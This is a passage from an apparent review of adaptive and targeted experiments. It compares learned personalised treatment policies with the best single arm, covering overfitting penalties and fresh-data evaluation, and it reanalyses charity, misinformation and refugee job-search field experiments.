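One way to calculate the penalty is to measure how much the class seems to gain from noise alone. In a two-arm experiment, each participant has a score that estimates the effect of treatment. The analyst flips the sign of each score with probability one half, which removes the real effects, and then finds the policy that looks best on the new scores. The analyst repeats both steps many times, averages the apparent gains and doubles the average to get the *Rademacher penalty*.

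Suppose there are 3,600 participants, sixteen equally common groups and two arms that are equally good everywhere, and outcomes have mean zero and variance 1. The penalty is about 0.027 for a single arm and 0.106 for a free choice in each group, so the method selects the personalised policy only if its estimated value is at least 0.08 higher. In this example the actual overstatement is only half the penalty, 0.013 for the single arm and 0.053 for the personalised policy, so the method favours the simpler class.

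Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan's other penalty uses held-out data. The analyst learns the best policy in each class from one part of the sample, then estimates their values on the rest and picks the policy with the highest estimate. This penalty is much easier to compute, and the estimates are unbiased in a randomised experiment because the held-out participants were not used to learn the policies. But holding out data leaves fewer participants for learning, and the comparison on the held-out part is noisy.

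In the example with four arms and a break-even point of 3,600, the analyst might hold out a third of the participants. If the policy differs from the best single arm for half of the population, the earlier variance formula gives the estimated difference between them a standard error of up to about 0.058. The personalisation gain is only 0.05, so chance strongly influences which option is selected. Choosing the wrong one does little harm near the break-even point, because both have about the same expected loss. Proving that a policy is better than a single arm is harder than choosing sensibly between them, and the next section discusses how to do it.

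Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan proved that their method comes close to the best compromise between approximation and estimation error, even if the analyst doesn't know which class offers it. Its expected regret is at most the smallest sum of expected penalty and approximation error over all the classes, plus two terms that shrink as 1/√n. For three classes, two equally likely arms and outcomes that vary over a range of 1, the first term can be dropped and the second is about 6.1/√n with the Rademacher penalty. With 10,000 participants, that is 0.061, which is more than the gain in the main example. The method probably does much better in practice, but the guarantee is too loose to show whether a modest gain is worth pursuing.

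Selection is most useful when the list includes classes between a single arm and the full policy. Suppose we add to the main example an intermediate class with M = 4 that captures 0.03 of the possible 0.05 gain. The table gives the sum of the two losses for each class.

| Participants | Single arm (M = 1) | Intermediate class (M = 4) | Full class (M = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | **0.095** | 0.109 | 0.179 |
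| 2,000 | 0.072 | **0.065** | 0.089 |
| 20,000 | 0.057 | 0.034 | **0.028** |

The single arm is the best choice up to about 1,100 participants, the intermediate class from there to 10,000, and the full class beyond that. The single arm and the full class break even at 3,600, but this no longer affects the choice because the intermediate class is better than both there. An experimenter with a medium-sized sample should therefore look for a few simple distinctions that capture most of the gain before giving up on personalisation.

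### Reasons that do not depend on the sample size

Some policies cannot be used, however much data there is. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan note that policymakers may face legal, ethical or political limits on how they use people's characteristics. Tetenov notes that people in public programmes may need to understand the rule that decides their treatment, and that a programme may not be allowed to treat the rich but not the poor, or to treat a different proportion of each racial group.

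These limits shrink the policy class and can remove much of the gain from personalisation. If the best arm depends only on a characteristic that the policymaker may not use, and no permitted characteristic predicts that characteristic, personalisation gains nothing and a single arm is the best permitted policy at any sample size. Giving everyone the same arm also satisfies the rule about equal proportions. But some limits still allow personalisation. A school might require that students with richer parents need higher grades to win a scholarship, and a policy that meets this requirement can still treat students very differently.

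Treatment costs can instead favour a personalised policy. In the job-training experiment, each offer of training cost an average of $774. After this cost, offering training to everyone gains $383 per applicant. With the cost included, the policy with a cut-off for each characteristic offers training to 83% of applicants and gains an estimated $687. Its lead over training everyone grows from $120 to $304 because it avoids spending on people who seem to benefit little. These estimates are not corrected for overfitting, and the confidence interval for the $687 includes zero.

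Limited capacity has a similar effect. Suppose a treatment improves outcomes by 0.5 in one half of the population and by 0.1 in the other. If there are enough places for everyone, the best policy treats everyone, and personalising gains nothing. If there are places for only half, "treat everyone" becomes a lottery, which raises the average outcome by 0.15, whereas giving the places to the group that benefits more raises it by 0.25.

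## What field experiments found when they compared the two

In a real experiment, unlike an invented example, the experimenter doesn't know the exact gain from personalisation, and will overestimate it if they choose and score a policy on the same participants. Three field experiments, on charities, online misinformation and job search, dealt with this problem in different ways and found different gains from personalisation.

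### Why the comparison needs fresh data

In the earlier example with sixteen groups, 3,600 participants and two arms that are equally good in every group, overfitting would lead the experimenter to report a personalisation gain of about 0.04. On new participants, the chosen policy and the chosen single arm would both score zero on average.

More data does not always solve this. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, simulated a treatment that helped 40% of people, harmed 30% and made no difference to the rest, so that many policies tied for best. They learned a policy, estimated its advantage over random assignment from the same data, and calculated a 95% confidence interval. The interval contained the true value only 51% to 66% of the time, and coverage did not improve as the sample grew from 2,000 to 15,000.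 In a second simulation, built on people's ratings of jokes, one arm was an exact copy of another, and the interval contained the true value at most about 10% of the time. The problem fades in large samples if one policy is clearly the best, but an experimenter can rarely be sure that one is.

The simple remedy is to run the experiment in two stages. In the *learning stage*, the experimenter collects data to choose both a policy and a best single arm. In the *evaluation stage*, the experimenter compares the two choices using only outcomes from new participants. Luck in the learning data can still lead to a bad choice, but it can no longer inflate the estimate of how well that choice performs.

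An experiment can assign most of its evaluation participants to the two candidates, the learned policy and the best single arm. In *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022) assigned 35% of evaluation participants by the learned policy, gave 35% the best single arm, and spread 30% evenly over all eight arms. When the policy's arm differs from the best single arm, a participant receives the policy's arm with probability 0.35 + 0.30/8 ≈ 39%, instead of 12.5%. For these participants, this cuts the variance of the policy's estimated value to about a third of what it would be under uniform assignment.

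### Learning and scoring in turn

To avoid holding participants back from learning, Whitehouse and colleagues developed a method that uses most of them for both purposes.

1. Learn a first policy from an initial group of participants.
2. Score this policy on the next batch. Each participant's score estimates how much better the policy does than a fixed baseline, such as giving everyone the control.
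3. Add the batch to the learning data, learn a new policy, and score it on the batch after that.
4. Average all the scores, with less weight on the noisier ones.

The experimenter scores each policy only on participants whose outcomes were not used to choose it. The result estimates the *value of policy improvement*, the value of the best policy in the class minus that of the baseline. The estimate tends to be too low because it averages over policies learned from only part of the data. Whitehouse and colleagues proved that in large samples this shortfall becomes negligible compared with the standard error, even if several policies tie for best.

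The method requires assignment probabilities that do not shrink too fast. In the first simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as intended when the lowest assignment probability stayed constant or fell slowly. When that probability fell in proportion to 1/√t, the intervals contained the true value only 77% to 82% of the time.

The value of policy improvement equals the personalisation gain only if the baseline is the best single arm, and the experimenter does not know in advance which arm that is. Zhaoqi Li and Emma Brunskill's K-fold personalization test, described in Stanford's *Statistical test helps judge the value of personalization* (2026), compares a policy directly with the best single arm. Whitehouse and colleagues note that the test's theory assumes treatment assignment did not depend on earlier outcomes.

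### A charity that almost everyone liked

Athey and colleagues asked survey participants about their age, politics, news habits and views on issues such as abortion and gun rights. Each participant then saw one charity and rated how people like them would feel about a $1,000 donation to it, on a scale from −10 to 10. The arms were the charities, the contexts were the survey answers, and the policies were shallow decision trees.

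The researchers ran two pilots with nine charities. The first had 2,463 participants, assigned uniformly. The second had 3,064, with an adaptive learning stage of only 500. The table gives the average rating on data not used for learning.

| | Best single arm | Tree of depth 1 | Tree of depth 2 | Tree of depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 5.19 (Greenpeace) | 6.89 | 6.34 | 6.28 |
| Second pilot | 6.29 (Salvation Army) | 6.32 | 6.81 | 5.89 |

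In the first pilot, all three trees did statistically significantly better than the single arm, and the simplest tree scored highest. In the second, no tree did significantly better than giving everyone the Salvation Army. The standard errors of the differences were between 0.5 and 0.7, so this pilot could not rule out a gain of one point for the two shallower trees.

The groups differed between the pilots. Liberals rated the Salvation Army 4.1 on average in the first pilot and 6.0 in the second, which used a different recruitment platform 17 months later. Political views still had large effects on some ratings in the second pilot, where Black Lives Matter scored 6.6 among liberals and −0.9 among conservatives. But the Salvation Army was close to the top in both groups, so knowing someone's politics hardly helped in choosing a charity for them. In *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*,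 Shchetkina and Berman (2024) developed a statistical model of when such differences make personalisation likely to beat the best single arm.

Athey and colleagues then removed the Salvation Army from the main experiment to illustrate what personalisation can gain when groups prefer different arms. They had also included charities such as the National Rifle Association because they expected people to disagree about them.

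### The main charity experiment

The main experiment had about 1,560 participants in the learning stage and 1,500 in the evaluation stage. The researchers assigned charities with their own method, *TreeBagging*.

1. Assign the first batch of participants uniformly.
2. Before each later batch, draw 50 random samples with replacement from the data so far, and learn a tree from each.
3. Assign each new participant a charity with a probability equal to the share of the 50 trees that recommend it for them, but never below a slowly falling minimum.
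4. At the end, keep the four charities that the trees recommend most often, and learn the final tree from the data on those four.

The minimum probability of assignment to each of the eight charities fell slowly. It was still about 8% after 1,500 participants, compared with 12.5% under uniform assignment, so the design stayed much closer to a classical trial than most bandit methods do.

Greenpeace was the best single arm in the learning data. In the evaluation stage it scored 4.687 and the learned policy scored 5.653, a difference of 0.966 (standard error 0.300, 95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 1.6). This is good evidence that the policy was better than Greenpeace alone for these charities and this population.

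The gain came from one group. The next table splits the evaluation participants by the charity that the policy chose for them.

| Policy's choice | Participants | Lead over Greenpeace | Standard error | Contribution to the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRA | 437 | 4.26 | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| Black Lives Matter | 461 | −0.31 | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| Planned Parenthood | 125 | −2.14 | 0.35 | −0.18 |
| Greenpeace | about 480 | 0 | – | 0 |

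For 39% of people, the policy chose a charity that did no better than Greenpeace or did clearly worse. A simpler policy that recommended the NRA to the first group and Greenpeace to everyone else would have gained about 1.24 instead of 0.97. The 1.24 is too optimistic because the simpler policy was chosen after looking at the evaluation data, but the comparison shows that a policy can beat the best single arm while still making many mistakes.

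The personalised policy scored 5.65 in an experiment that had removed the Salvation Army, which scored 6.29 in the second pilot on the same recruitment platform four months earlier. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but adding this one widely liked arm may have raised the score more than personalising among the other eight. With a standard error of 0.30, a true gain had to be about 0.84 to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant, so an experiment of this size could reliably detect only a large gain.

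### Uniform assignment against the bandits

Running the experiment many times with different assignment rules would have cost too much, so Athey and colleagues simulated it. They fitted models of people's ratings to the second pilot's data, generated thousands of artificial experiments, and compared five rules. The table shows losses relative to the best policy in the version of the simulation with the largest differences between people.

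| Assignment rule | Value of the learned policy | Average loss per learning-stage participant |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.031 | 5.553 |
| Thompson sampling | 5.994 | 4.179 |
| Exploration sampling | 6.028 | 4.325 |
| Top-two sampling | 6.014 | 4.315 |
| TreeBagging | 6.096 | 4.439 |

Uniform assignment led to slightly better policies than the three standard bandit methods in all four versions of this simulation. The researchers suspect that those methods drop arms too quickly, another example of the conflict between the two kinds of regret. TreeBagging led to policies about 1% better than uniform assignment did and reduced participants' losses by about 20%. Part of the 1% may come from discarding four weak charities before learning the final tree, which an experimenter could also do after uniform assignment.

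A second set of simulations, fitted to the main experiment's data, weakens the case against standard bandits. TreeBagging was again ahead by about 1%, but uniform assignment and the standard methods were roughly tied, with each ahead in some versions. In both sets, the assignment rule made little difference to the final policy but a much larger one to the participants, who did worst under uniform assignment every time.

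### Misinformation in Kenya and Nigeria

Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, tested treatments meant to make people more careful about sharing false COVID-19 claims. They recruited Facebook users through advertisements and surveyed them with a chatbot. Participants saw true and false posts before and after the treatment and said whether they would share each one, publicly or in a private message. The outcome, *sharing discernment*, subtracts one point for every intention to share a false post and adds half a point for every intention to share a true one.

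The learning stage had 4,761 participants and 40 arms. Each arm combined one of eight messages (including no message) with one of five labels on the posts (including no label). The researchers used a form of Thompson sampling that took participants' characteristics into account and set a minimum probability of assignment to each arm. Even so, some arms had as few as 89 participants. Adaptive assignment raised average discernment during this stage by an estimated 0.011 (standard error 0.033), so there was no detectable benefit to participants.

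For the evaluation stage, the researchers recruited 10,531 new people and compared the most promising arms and a learned policy with a control group.

| | Improvement in discernment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy nudge for everyone | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| Facebook's tips for everyone | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Learned policy | 0.069 | 0.032 |
| Policy restricted to the nudge and the tips | 0.095 | 0.033 |

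The accuracy nudge asks people to consider whether a post is accurate. The learned policy could assign any of four messages, but it assigned the nudge to 83% of people. It could therefore do better than giving everyone the nudge only through its choices for the other 17%, and its estimated lead was 0.003.

The restricted policy did better. It gave the nudge to 79% of people and the tips to the rest, and beat giving everyone the nudge by 0.029, with a standard error of 0.013. This standard error is much smaller than those in the table because both policies give most people the same treatment.

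The result is weaker than it looks, because Offer-Westort and colleagues had not preregistered the restricted policy. They learned it from the learning stage and scored it on the evaluation stage, so they did not reuse the same data. But they compared each of two policies with the nudge and found a gain for one. The p-value for that gain was 0.032, and doubling it to account for the two comparisons gives 0.064.

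The researchers attribute this to overfitting caused by choosing among more messages, which agrees with the theory that a smaller policy class needs less data. However, they also changed what the policy maximised, from discernment to a reduction in false sharing, because people's responses differed mainly in whether they shared false posts. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this change from that of having fewer arms.

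### Which single arm was best remained unclear

Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, reanalysed the data with a method that keeps a list of policies that could still be the best. It works like successive elimination, except that the analyst does not control the assignment of participants. With probability at least 1 − α, the list never loses the best policy, however often the analyst checks it. *Anytime-valid* is the name for guarantees of this kind. If one policy is strictly the best, the number of participants needed to isolate it grows roughly as

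(log m + log log(1/Δ)) / Δ²,

where m is the number of candidates and Δ is the difference in value between the best two. In simulations, stopping early saved about 20% of the planned sample when Δ was 25% larger than the planners had assumed, and 60% to 80% when it was two to three times as large.

Molitor's reanalysis compared eight single arms: the seven messages and the control. The method ruled out two arms after about 1,000 participants, then one each after about 4,000, 11,000 and 13,000. Three were left after all 15,292 observations: the accuracy nudge, the Facebook tips and a pledge. This shows that even a large experiment can fail to identify the best single arm. The reanalysis included no personalised policies, so it does not compare the data needed to choose one arm with the data needed to learn a policy.

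The restricted policy's results suggest why. The nudge beat the tips by 0.066 in the group that the policy assigned the nudge, and lost to them by 0.186 in the other group. Over the whole population, the nudge leads by only about 0.013, so at the precision of this evaluation stage, it would take roughly 200,000 participants to pick the better of the two with 95% probability. By the earlier formula for ρ, finding each group's better message would take about a twentieth as much data as finding the better single message for everyone.

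This seems to be a real case where the policy is easier to learn than the best arm. But both estimates are noisy, and the formula assumes that the experimenter already knows the two groups, whereas Offer-Westort and colleagues first had to discover from the learning data which characteristics separate them.

### Job search in Jordan

In *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2021) tested ways to help 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians find work. The arms were a cash grant of about $92, information about interviews and workers' rights, a nudge to plan the job search, and a control. The researchers divided people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, education and work experience.

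The researchers assigned arms with the Tempered Thompson Algorithm. With probability 0.2, a participant received one of the four arms at random. Otherwise, they used Thompson sampling within the participant's group. Every arm therefore had at least a 5% chance of being assigned in every group. The outcome was whether the participant had a paid job six weeks later, so they had to assign arms uniformly for the first six weeks.

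No single arm had a clear effect at six weeks. Employment was 4.9% in the control group, and the estimated effects were 0.6 percentage points for cash, 0.3 for the nudge and −0.5 for information. The researchers nevertheless reported that targeting raised employment by one percentage point, or 20%, and repeated the figure in the journal version, *An adaptive targeted field experiment* (2023).

The working paper describes this number in one place as the effect of giving each group its best arm, and in another as the advantage over the best single arm. The second reading is probably right, because Whitehouse and colleagues report a gain over the control of 1.7 points from the same statistical model, and subtracting 0.6 for cash leaves about one.

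On either reading, the estimate comes from the same data the researchers used to choose the arms, with no separate evaluation stage. They relied instead on a hierarchical model, which limits exaggeration if the model's assumptions hold. Each group had little data. The 16 groups and four arms make 64 combinations, with an average of 59 people in each, and only about three of those 59 had a job after six weeks.

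The estimated gain over the control also cannot be negative, because it is the highest expected employment under any arm in each group, including the control, minus the expected employment under the control. A positive estimate is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the interval around it provides most of the information.

Whitehouse and colleagues reanalysed the experiment with their method, using the control as the baseline and learning a new policy each day. The table gives gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

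| | Hierarchical model | Policies scored on later participants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, six weeks | 1.7 (0.1 to 3.3) | 0.3 (−2.0 to 2.5) |
| Everyone, two months | 4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 2.1 (−1.5 to 5.7) |
| Everyone, four months | 2.7 (0.6 to 4.9) | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.5) |
| Syrians, two months | 8.3 (4.1 to 12.6) | 7.1 (1.3 to 13.0) |
| Syrians, four months | 5.0 (1.5 to 8.7) | 3.4 (−0.7 to 7.5) |

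The estimates in the last column are all lower, and only one is clearly above zero. In all but one case, their intervals are wide enough to include the hierarchical model's estimate, so the results don't show whether that model overestimates the gain or the more cautious method fails to detect a real one.

Both columns measure effects relative to the control group, so neither isolates the effect of personalisation. Caria and colleagues found that cash alone raised employment among Syrians by 3.8 points after four months. This is close to the 3.4 points in the table, so for Syrians most of the benefit may come from the cash rather than from deciding who should get it. Choosing between nationalities may still matter, since they found essentially no positive effects on Jordanians' employment.

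An evaluation stage would have needed many more participants than the whole experiment's 3,770 to test for a gain of one percentage point over the best single arm. With employment near 5%, an 80% chance of detecting that gain requires about 15,000 new participants if the policy gives everyone a different treatment from the single arm, and half as many if it does so for half of the people.

The choice of outcome also limited what the adaptive design could do. Because employment hardly responded within six weeks, each of the four arms still received close to 25% of participants overall. When Caria and colleagues simulated the same experiment with employment after two months as the outcome, they found that the algorithm could have doubled the employment gains of a standard trial. A later outcome would have been more informative but would have delayed every adjustment.

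### How far these results reach

None of the three experiments measured how much more data it takes to learn a policy than to choose a single arm. That would require doing both with samples of several sizes and evaluating each result on the same new participants. The charity pilots and the main experiment had learning stages of different sizes, but they also differed in their arms, populations and assignment rules.

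Of the three experiments, only the charity experiment found a clear gain in a planned comparison of a learned policy with the best single arm on fresh data. Athey and colleagues warn that it may not be representative, since they designed it with personalisation in mind. Two of the experiments measured what people said they felt or intended. None of the gains reported here is net of the cost of collecting people's characteristics or of running several treatments side by side.

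In both experiments with an evaluation stage, the gain came from a minority of participants for whom the best single arm was a poor choice (29% in the charity experiment and 21% in the misinformation experiment). This fits Stanford's summary of Li and Brunskill's results, that personalisation mainly helps when a subgroup is actively harmed. If that pattern is general, a pilot should first look for a sizeable group that does badly on the leading arm, which is much simpler than learning the best arm for each person.
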